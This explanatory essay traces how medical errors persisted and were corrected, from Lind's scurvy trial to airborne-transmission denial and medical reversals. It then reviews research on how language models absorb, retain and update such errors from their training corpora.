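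Readers of Lind's *A treatise of the scurvy* (1753) could easily have missed the result of his trial, which he described in four pages of a 450-page book, without a subheading. He summarised 54 earlier works and concluded that scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, made worse by foul air, poor diet and lack of exercise. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that the trial looks decisive to modern readers because they know about vitamin C, whereas Lind remained baffled by the disease. He wrote that citrus fruits had "stood the test of nearly 200 years", but Milne finds no place where he plainly says that their juice cures scurvy. In the 1772 edition he reported relieving hundreds of patients with lemon juice, but he also recommended an infusion of malt, which has almost no vitamin C.

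Fresh fruit was expensive and did not keep, so Lind devised a concentrated juice, or "rob", for long voyages. A modern analysis found practically no vitamin C in it. A ship's surgeon who gave his men Lind's rob and watched them get worse would have had good reason to doubt that lemons cured scurvy.

### The wait until 1795

The Admiralty ordered lemon juice for the fleet in 1795, after the physician Gilbert Blane had championed it. Milne finds little evidence that Lind ever clearly recommended lemon juice to the Admiralty, although the usual story is that Lind proved the cure and officials ignored him for more than forty years. Milne traces this story to the *Dictionary of National Biography* of 1893, whose entry on Lind used the delay to illustrate "administrative torpor". A review published in 2021, *Do Certain Flavonoid IMPS Have a Vital Function?*, still credits Lind with recommending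 that sailors be made to take lemon juice.

Other remedies had good testimonials. *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease, describes how Captain James Cook relied on sauerkraut on his voyage of 1772–75 and reported that he had lost none of his 112 men to scurvy. Cook also took on fresh food whenever he could, so no one could tell from his success which part of the diet had protected the crew.

The difficulty of preserving juice explains only part of the delay. In the 1780s Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, asked for preserved lime or lemon juice in place of malt essence and "stinking" sauerkraut. He had seen a Dutch ship, captured in 1782, that carried more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice in casks. A naval hospital used some of it and found it little worse than fresh juice.

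### Lemons, limes and bad meat

The navy now had a remedy that worked, but many physicians wrongly credited its acid. In 1800 Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as the freshest fruit. The crystals contain no vitamin C, so his patients probably recovered because they were also eating fresh food. Lind's trial had already included two other acids, vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid, and neither had done much good.

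Some physicians rejected lemons as a cure for scurvy. *Observations on the Healthy and Diseased Properties of the Blood*, a nineteenth-century review, ridicules a Dr Stevens who had seen one case of scurvy in twenty years in the West Indies. The patient had been taking citric acid to ward off yellow fever, so Stevens blamed the acid and denied that such acids cured the disease.

According to the BBC's *James Lind*, the belief that acid prevented scurvy led the Admiralty in the 1860s to switch from lemons to cheaper limes from a British plantation in the Caribbean. Limes are about as acid as lemons but have roughly half the vitamin C, and storage and boiling destroyed much of that. The navy gave up a better remedy because it didn't know what made it work. Few people noticed the change, probably because steamships had shortened most voyages and crews reached fresh food before they fell ill.

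Polar explorers still went without fresh food for long enough to get scurvy. Many men on the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 got it although their ships carried lime juice. Some doctors concluded that the juice had never been the real remedy and that scurvy came from poisons in badly preserved meat. This theory fitted the facts quite well, since crews who lived on tinned meat fell ill and those who ate fresh seal stayed healthy. The actual reason was that fresh meat contains some vitamin C and canning destroys most of it. On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition (1901–04), the doctors inspected the tins, but scurvy broke out anyway, and fresh seal meat ended it. Believers in the tainted-meat theory could take the cure as support.

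In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, reopened the question by accident. They were studying beriberi, a nerve and heart disease that affected sailors, and fed guinea pigs grain to try to produce it. The animals developed scurvy instead, and fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented it. The choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few animals that, like humans, can't make vitamin C. Researchers could now test one food after another in weeks. During the First World War, British researchers used guinea pigs to compare lemon and lime juice and found lime much weaker.

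The news spread slowly. In August 1911, on his last expedition, Scott wrote in his diary about a lecture in which the surgeon Edward Atkinson still gave tainted food as the first cause of scurvy. Chemists isolated vitamin C in 1928.

### Babies on their fronts

In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors began to recommend putting babies to sleep on their fronts, which is more dangerous than putting them on their backs. Mothers had commonly used the safer position, according to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, an article that uses the episode as a warning about weak evidence. Benjamin Spock, an American paediatrician, recommended front sleeping in his best-selling *Baby and Child Care* from the 1956 edition until 1985. He and others thought that a baby on its back might choke on vomit, and that front sleepers cried less and had less flattened heads.

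Front sleeping increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby under a year old. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* cites studies in which the odds of SIDS were between 2.3 and 13.1 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs. No family doctor could have seen this in their own patients. Suppose SIDS kills one in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs and three in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts. A doctor who cared for 2,000 babies over ten years would expect two deaths if they all slept on their backs and six if they all slept on their fronts, and would not know which number was normal. By the formula used earlier for bloodletting, a study that followed babies from birth would need about 7,800 in each group to detect this difference.

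Researchers could learn much more cheaply from case-control studies, which compare how babies who died had been sleeping with how similar babies who lived had slept. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) collected such studies and also looked up what books on baby care had recommended since 1940. They found that the books had often recommended front sleeping between 1943 and 1988, based on untested theory. By 1970, the pooled studies already showed that the odds of SIDS were nearly three times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in that year might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

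The evidence in 1970 was clear that sleeping on the front was riskier for babies, but not how much riskier, since the margin of error ran from about 1.2 to 7.5 times the odds. The estimate of preventable deaths also assumes that parents would have heard the new advice and followed it. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) associates the advice to put babies on their backs with a sharp fall in sleep-related deaths in the United States in the late 1990s, but one mother in five still uses another position. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that Finland revised its guidelines in 2000, while its maternity clinics often went on recommending the side, which is safer than the front but riskier than the back. Even so, a review of the evidence in 1970 would very probably have saved thousands of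 babies.

Spock's side was right about one thing. In Finland, flattened heads became more common as back sleeping spread.

### Chapin against the air

Some diseases do spread through the air, but after miasma theory collapsed, medicine came to deny this. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jose Jimenez and colleagues attribute the denial mostly to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, and his book *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910).

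Chapin had a good case against the old theory. Cholera, malaria and childbed fever had turned out to spread by other routes. Researchers had also shown that healthy-looking people could carry germs, which explained many cases that had seemed to come from the air. Precautions against contact had worked well in a new Providence hospital. Chapin also had a practical motive, since he found it impossible to teach people to avoid contact while they were convinced that air was the main danger. He thought most people would be relieved to be "freed from the specter of infected air".

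His argument had two flaws. He found little evidence that common diseases spread through the air and treated this as a reason to discard the idea, although hardly anyone could then measure airborne germs well. He also noted that people mostly catch diseases from someone close by, and took this as a sign that the diseases spread through large drops of spit, which soon fall to the ground. But the finest particles in a person's breath are also most concentrated near the mouth, so both theories predict that people close by are most at risk.

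Chapin left open whether tuberculosis spread through the air. Later officials were less cautious. Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at the agency that became the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), wrote in 1951 that airborne infection had yet to be proved important in nature. He and his colleagues had reduced crowding in military barracks, and when illness fell, they attributed the drop to less exposure to droplets. But the extra space would also have diluted infected air.

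In the 1930s William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and his wife Mildred Wells, a physician, tried to revive the question of whether diseases spread through the air, and critics accused them of bringing back miasma. They put ultraviolet lamps high up in schoolrooms to kill floating germs, and cases of measles and chickenpox fell sharply. Later trials elsewhere gave mixed results, and many people concluded that the theory had failed. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the children in those trials also spent hours together in places without lamps, such as school buses.

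The Wellses' side won the argument over tuberculosis in 1962. William Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three a month became infected. None did in a second group that breathed the same air after ultraviolet treatment. Doctors accepted that tuberculosis spread through the air, but did not accept the same for measles and chickenpox until the 1980s. They had never asked for such proof of the droplet theory. A review at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route for any disease.

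### Five microns

Medical guidelines also repeated a number whose original meaning had been lost. They called respiratory particles larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) "droplets", which supposedly fell within a metre or two, and smaller ones "aerosols", which floated. In *How did we get here*, Katherine Randall and colleagues traced the citations back from World Health Organization (WHO) and CDC documents. Where the guidelines gave a source, the citations often led to William Wells's papers of 1934, but Wells had not mentioned 5 microns. He put the boundary at about 100 microns, the size above which a drop reaches the floor before it dries out.

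In still air, small particles fall at a speed proportional to the square of their diameter. A 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, while a 100-micron drop takes five or six seconds. Indoor air is never still, so a 5-micron particle can easily cross a room.

Randall and colleagues think the 5-micron cutoff came from studies of the lungs. Industrial hygienists in the 1930s and 1940s had found that only particles below about 5 microns reach the deepest parts, where tuberculosis takes hold. Because tuberculosis was the only disease that doctors accepted as airborne in the 1960s, they seem to have confused the size of particle that infects the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. In a 1964 speech, Langmuir used 5 microns to separate droplets from aerosols, and said he chose it because of where particles settle in the lungs. Later writers repeated the number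 but left out his reason. This account is a reconstruction, since Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone made the mistake explicitly, but it fits the citations well.

Readers had simplified the work of an earlier authority, the German hygienist Carl Flügge, in the same way. In the 1890s he showed that people spread tuberculosis through fresh droplets from the mouth. He used "droplet" for particles of every size, and his team waited up to five hours for the smallest to settle on their plates. In one of his school's experiments, bacteria from the mouth reached 2 metres when a person spoke and 9 metres when he sneezed. Later doctors cited Flügge as showing that only large drops matter and that they fall close by.

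### What the error cost in the pandemic

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called the contrary claim misinformation. It recommended close-fitting respirators for hospital staff only during certain procedures, such as inserting breathing tubes. In April 2021 it acknowledged that aerosols were important, and in December it stated clearly on one web page that the virus spreads through the air over short and long distances. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, suggest that airborne spread may be the dominant route for several respiratory viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19.

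Because people expected infection to spread by droplets, they disinfected surfaces and kept their distance. Distance helps against aerosols too, so the wrong theory still led to some good advice, as miasma theory had. But it also led schools to spend billions of dollars on plastic screens, which stop spit but may trap infected air. It also made officials slow to recommend ventilation, outdoor meetings, and masks for people who were indoors but well apart.

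Jimenez and colleagues call the denial perhaps one of the largest errors in the history of public health. They did not estimate how many people it killed, and they were not neutral, since several of them had campaigned to change the WHO's position. Chapin's book was only one cause of the denial. Respirators were also scarce, ventilation was expensive, and officials who had called the idea misinformation would have been embarrassed to adopt it. But the evidence that the main claim was wrong is strong.

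In 2024 the WHO dropped the fixed size that had divided droplets from aerosols. It now uses the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of all sizes, which can spread "through the air" either by being breathed in or by landing on a person's eyes, nose or mouth.

### How often accepted practices are overturned

Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, give modern medicine a regular way to find its errors. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted how often such trials overturn treatments that doctors already use. They reviewed trials published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They called an established practice a "medical reversal" if it turned out to be no better than an older or lesser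 one.

| Trials of a medical practice | Number |
|---|---|
| All randomised trials | 3,017 |
| Practice used only in trials so far | 1,373 |
| Established practice, positive or inconclusive result | 1,229 |
| Established practice, no better than older or lesser care | 415 |
| Reversals left after removing 19 that systematic reviews refuted | 396 |

National guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore them had clots in the deep veins, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who did not. Adverse effects occurred in 5 per cent of patients with the stockings and 1 per cent of those without.

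Reversals made up 13 per cent of all the trials, or 24 per cent of the 1,644 that tested established practices. Neither figure is the share of medical practices that are wrong, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The list also counts trials rather than separate practices, so two of its 20 published examples concern the same heart operation.

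Trials can also miss real benefits. If all 1,644 established practices had worked as well as the researchers hoped, and each trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, about 330 trials would still have missed the benefit. One of the listed reversals concerns yearly breast screening from the age of 40. Women invited to it had 17 per cent fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from 34 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. The result was too uncertain to show that screening doesn't work, and in 2024 an American expert panel recommended screening every two years from 40, partly on other evidence. Chapin had made a similar mistake when he treated a lack of proof for airborne infection as evidence against it.

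Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals on the list, about one in eight of the trials of established practices. The reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and 78 had no review.

Other counts vary widely. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarised in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, examined 363 papers, all from one journal, that re-tested practices. It found that 40 per cent of the practices were no better than what they had replaced, while 22 per cent of the papers were inconclusive. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* found estimates from 16 to 46 per cent in the literature. The lowest came from 45 highly cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found smaller effects in another seven. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional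 analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals in three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, 44 per cent of them concerning drugs.

Doctors then have to hear of a reversal and act on it, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues say happens slowly and against resistance. Even after a journal retracts a study, the documents that doctors use may still rely on it. Meta-analyses pool the results of many trials, and *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) identified 218 whose results changed substantially once the researchers removed retracted trials. They came from 68 systematic reviews, and 157 clinical guidelines drew on those reviews. Some of the guidelines may be older than the retractions, but a doctor who follows one today has no easy way to tell that part of its evidence has been retracted.

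## What a language model learns from a corpus that contains an error

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns only from a corpus, the text its developers have collected. A doctor who doubts a guideline can look up the trials behind it, but the model can't do this while it is learning. It also sees no patients, so everything it learns about medicine at this stage is testimony. A large corpus will contain old textbooks and retracted papers alongside the works that corrected them.

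### The loss

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the average loss as low as possible.

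Suppose a corpus has 100 passages that are identical up to the words "cholera comes from". After that, 90 continue with bad air and 10 with water (treating each answer as one token). If the model gives bad air a probability of q and water the rest, its average loss is

loss = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0.9. The lowest loss therefore comes from reproducing the proportions in the corpus.

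| Probability of "bad air" | Probability of "water" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.08 |

The model in the last row is closest to the truth about cholera, but its loss is more than six times the minimum. The formula doesn't depend on which claim about cholera is true, so it would give the same result if the 90 passages were right and the 10 were wrong.

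A model that matches the corpus is doing what Boyd and Richerson call unbiased copying. If it samples each token according to its probability, it will blame bad air 90 times in 100. If it always picks the most probable token, it will blame bad air every time, as an extreme conformist would. The loss depends on the number of passages, regardless of who wrote them. Unless the developers remove duplicates, ninety reprints of one physician's sentence count as much as sentences from ninety physicians, so the model treats dependent reports as independent ones.

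### Dates and other cues

Real passages differ from one another. Suppose each of the 100 passages carries a date, with 90 from before 1880 and 10 from later. The stated cause is bad air in 88 of the older passages and water in 2. In the newer ones, it is bad air in 2 and water in 8. The totals are the same as before, but a model that uses the date can give bad air a probability of 0.98 in an older passage and 0.2 in a newer one. Its average loss falls from 0.33 to 0.15.

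So a model can lower its loss by learning both theories and when to expect each. Other cues, such as old spelling, a journal's name or the tone of a web forum, work the same way. A vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, would have few or no newer passages to learn from.

A lot of miasma theory in a corpus is less worrying because a model can predict a Victorian pamphlet well and still blame water for cholera when a question looks like one from a modern examination. But pretraining does not push the model to drop the false theory, since the theory helps the model predict the old pages. When a question has no cue, or a cue that the corpus associates with the error, the model may repeat the error. Developers later adjust the model using feedback on its answers, which can change the theory it gives by default.

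### Scattered errors and one false rule

In the cholera example, all the wrong passages agreed with each other. Suppose instead that 50 passages name water as the cause and the other 50 are split evenly among ten other causes. A model that matches the corpus gives water a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. If it always writes the most probable answer, it will always name water. It would look as if the model had worked out the truth, although it has only learned how often each answer appears in the corpus.

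This is a problem for experiments that compare the right answer with one wrong answer, as most do. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided it by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his program for making errors could produce:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong))

If the corpus gives the right answer as often as it gives wrong ones, a model that only matches frequencies answers correctly 50 per cent of the time, however many different wrong answers there are.

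Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with worked solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions had random errors, which follow no common rule. In the other, they had coherent errors, which follow the same false rule for each type of problem. For example, the wrong solutions might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c. He trained networks of four sizes from scratch on each version, with four runs of each. The table shows the average results. The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong answers had the same length, because shorter answers tend to get more probability.

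| Parameters | Random errors: share of the right answer | Random errors: problems on which the right answer beat one wrong answer | Coherent errors: share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

When errors were random, the networks with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the right answer. That is 9 points above neutral, whereas the advantage appears to be 37 points in the usual comparison, shown in the third column. When the errors followed one false rule, networks of every size assigned about half the probability, or slightly less, to the right answer.

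The figures at the top of the second column are low because small networks spread some probability over wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus, not because they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained networks on a related set of problems with no wrong answers, the largest gave the right answers 99.7 per cent of the probability and the smallest only 64.1 per cent. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the advantage against random errors appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million. A network of about 418 million parameters with a newer design gave 56.3 per cent against random errors and 49.7 per cent against coherent ones. The advantage therefore seems real but modest, and it doesn't clearly grow with size.

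Random errors had less influence than their frequency would predict, even when they outnumbered right solutions. With four different random errors for every right solution, a model that matched frequencies would be right 20 per cent of the time. The networks with 86 million parameters were right 36 per cent of the time, though this result comes from only two runs.

When most of the solutions followed one coherent false rule, the smallest networks usually favoured the false answer. They gave it more probability on 72 per cent of the problems when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90 per cent when 80 per cent did. A network that matched the frequencies in the corpus perfectly would favour the false answer on every problem in both cases, so these networks weren't exaggerating the majority. They were probably too small to match the frequencies accurately.

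Krestnikov also tried coherent errors on ordinary text by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Networks trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs gave the true version a higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

### Withdrawn claims and an exception

The paper's title comes from an explanation that its experiments did not support. A model that predicts text well can compress it, because text it gives a high probability takes less information to record. Krestnikov proposed that a correct rule takes little information to store, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. If so, the more complicated a false rule is, the more strongly the model should favour the right answer over it.

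He first tested this by giving each type of problem several false rules and choosing among them at random. With one false rule, the smallest networks favoured the right answer on 47 per cent of problems, and with two they favoured it on 79 per cent. This was the main evidence in the first version of the paper. But when he added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, the right answer's share was 47.9 per cent with one false rule and 47.8 per cent with two. The second rule had only split the probability of the wrong answers between two forms.

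Krestnikov then used a single false rule that had to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, as the rule got longer, the share of the right answer rose from 56 to 72 per cent when measured against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell slightly, from 56 to 51 per cent, when measured against all possible wrong answers. He has withdrawn the claims that longer false rules lose more and that the advantage against random errors appears at every size. He has also withdrawn the claim that coherent errors beat the truth, a result that was mostly an effect of answer length.

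The simplest rule in the second test is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. It adds the same number to the first multiplication in every problem and leaves the other steps correct. Although this is a single coherent rule, the right answer got 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference, so it isn't clear which coherent errors escape.

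In another experiment, the size of the error depended on a digit visible in the problem, so the wrong answers varied but a network could learn to predict them. In networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share of the probability fell to between 43 and 45 per cent, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for random errors. The right answer was still more probable than the wrong answer in the corpus. It's therefore unclear whether these networks moved towards the false system or their predictions only became more spread out.

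Krestnikov did these experiments alone, and the mathematics in them is artificial. His largest networks had about three billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and he makes no claims about those systems. His method also needs a complete list of the possible wrong answers, which nobody could write for a question about medicine. But he found the flaws in his own first version and published the results that refuted it, which is a reason to trust what remains.

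### Humours and false algebra

Humoral medicine looks more like the coherent errors than the random ones. A student of Galen's scheme could work out which humour was supposed to have caused a new complaint from the heat, the season and the kind of swelling. A network could learn that pattern and predict what a Galenic physician would write about a case it had never seen. The random errors are more like a physician misreading a pulse or a scribe skipping a line. If Krestnikov's results carry over, a model trained on medieval medicine would discount such slips a little but keep the humoral doctrine.

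The comparison is loose. His networks were trained on the right answer as often as the wrong one, but a medieval corpus contains no account of bacteria. For most of the history of humoral medicine, a model trained on the writing of the time would have no right answer to favour. The experiments in which the false rule appeared more often than the true one are closer, and a corpus from 1850 might be a fair match for them.

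The doctrine also varied more than a rule of algebra does, even among the Hippocratic writings. The experiment with the visible digit may be a better model, because a physician's answer also changed from case to case in a way that readers could learn.

Medical books also contain reports of what happened to patients, which can contradict a false theory, but little in the corpus could contradict the false algebra. In a side experiment, Krestnikov made some of the problems depend on checks from another branch of mathematics, and the smallest networks then favoured the right answer on 71 per cent of problems despite a coherent false rule. He did not repeat this with his better measure, so it is weak evidence that a corpus with more cross-checks would teach fewer errors.

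Finally, he gave the right and wrong answers the same style. In earlier experiments he cites, models trained on conflicting claims followed the more formal and better-presented text. This tendency resembles prestige bias and would favour a learned commentary on Galen over a patient's complaint.

### Popular misconceptions and race-based medicine

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The training loss explains this fairly well, since it rewards predicting what people write, including their misconceptions, and larger models are better at this. The questions have been public for five years and are probably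 in many corpora, along with their answers. A high score from a new model is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped repeating misconceptions in general.

Medicine has its own misconceptions about race. For years, doctors estimated kidney function and lung capacity with formulas that adjusted for whether a patient was Black, and a 2016 study found that medical students and residents held false beliefs about racial differences in skin thickness and pain. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions on these topics, five times each, and two physicians read every answer.

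All four chatbots gave some answers based on debunked claims. Both OpenAI models sometimes used race when explaining how to calculate kidney function, and justified this by claiming that Black people have different muscle mass. All four described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist. But all four correctly denied that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 answered the question about pain correctly in every run.

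No chatbot mentioned race when asked how to calculate lung capacity, but all of them gave race-based answers when asked how to calculate it for a Black man or woman. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that normal values are 10 to 15 per cent lower for Black people. Most passages that mention both race and lung capacity probably adjust for race, so a model that matches its corpus would do the same when a question mentions both. Omiye and colleagues suggest that feedback from human graders may have corrected the answers on notorious topics such as genetics. They couldn't check this because the companies don't disclose how they train their models.

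They tested chatbots from the summer of 2023. *Same child, different risk*, a later article on childhood obesity, cites their study among its evidence that leading models reproduce demographic biases, but we can't know from 2023 results how current models would answer the same nine questions.

### A phrase from a bad scan

Models can also pick up errors that no one believed. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. When someone digitised them decades later, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced this history in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They think the phrase arose a second time in Iran, where two papers used it in 2017 and 2019, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning"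 differ by one dot. The belief about garlic and magnets may have begun with a similar slip.

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. The phrase had become more frequent in the 2020s, presumably as researchers began to write with the help of these models.

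A model can learn such a rare phrase from a corpus of billions of pages because the loss depends on what follows a given passage. If the only copy of a passage continues with nonsense, the model sees no other continuation to learn. The researchers prompted the models with the text that contained the error, so the results show that the models had stored it, but not how often they would write the phrase without that prompt.

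People were slow to correct it too. One of the papers, from 2024, had an editor at the publisher Elsevier as its senior author. Elsevier told Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on withdrawn research, that it was "content" with the wording, but later issued a correction for a paper that used the phrase. A developer could remove the phrase from the corpus with a simple search, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

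### Retracted papers

A journal usually publishes a retraction once, while the original claim may already be in hundreds of articles and news reports. Training on all of these texts does not necessarily teach a model to connect the retraction with the earlier copies of the claim.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three publicly downloadable models without internet access. He chose 161 high-profile articles retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted.

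| Model | Retracted articles it identified | Retracted articles it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 132 (82%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 136 (84%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 142 (88%) |

The models had learned something about retractions. All three identified the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would have produced an average of about 0.5 such agreements. They called a sound article retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. But when they gave details of a retraction, they usually got the reasons wrong.

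The answers to Thelwall's question may understate what the models had stored, because the models often responded as if he had asked them to inspect the text, answering that nothing in the title or abstract pointed to a retraction. They were no better at finding bad papers by reading them. When asked whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors of method, Gemma 3 answered yes for 97 to 100 per cent of the articles in each journal.

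Removing a claim after a model has learned it is also difficult. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, some of which came from 91 retracted papers. They trained small models to stop answering one set correctly, then tested them on the other. If the training had removed the claims themselves, the models should have failed both sets.

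One common method cut the model OLMo's share of exact answers about the retracted papers from 88 to 45 per cent on the questions used for training, but only from 85 to 78 per cent on the other questions. A harsher method made Llama fail both sets, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 65 to 51 per cent. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. Both models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

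### Outdated guidelines

Medical advice also changes without anyone retracting a paper. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, updates many of its reviews when new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found that the conclusion had changed on 512 of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while a 2019 review found that they may help a little.

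They asked eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would give the outdated one about 33 per cent of the time. Six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old verdicts than with the new ones. Many of the verdicts had changed from "insufficient" to a firm conclusion, so a model that gave the outdated one was often missing a finding rather than believing a false one. The results show that the models knew Cochrane's conclusions poorly, but they are much weaker evidence that the models held on to old errors.

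The training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, is public, so they could count how often each review's title appeared in it. The average count fell almost steadily with the year of publication. Text about an old conclusion has had longer to accumulate, so a model that matches frequencies will learn the old conclusion better than the one that replaced it. The models also scored lower on questions from after 2016, even though their training data extended years past that.

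An outdated answer from a language model can affect a patient's treatment. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. In 2025 the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for the drug after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer, the most common type of bladder cancer. A model trained on older data could still recommend it and cite evidence that was good at the time.

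A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving the model the current guideline when it answers. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, measured how well this works. They collected 1,709 changes in medical guidelines, gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline, and asked for current advice. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revised recommendation.

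| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models. About 8 per cent of its answers were clinically incorrect, compared with 14 to 26 per cent for the eleven models that anyone can download. This is the clearest evidence that newer models have improved, although even GPT-5.6 Sol left out part of the revision in more than a fifth of cases. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3 4B and found that 144 did not include the whole revision, and that 61 of those 144 were clinically wrong. GPT-5 had also helped to build the test, but its judgements agreed well with the clinicians'.

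Only 5.9 per cent of Qwen3 4B's answers kept outdated advice, which accounts for a minority of these failures. More often, an answer left out a condition, such as which patients a treatment is for, or gave the wrong strength of recommendation. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to put the updated evidence first, outdated advice fell to 4.3 per cent of answers, but the share that included the whole revision rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent.

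## Language models trained only on old texts

All the models in those experiments learned from text that included modern medicine as well as the old errors. A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so it is in nearly the same position as a student who had only the books of his time. If a model trained on text from before 1850 blamed cholera on water, it would contradict most of its corpus.

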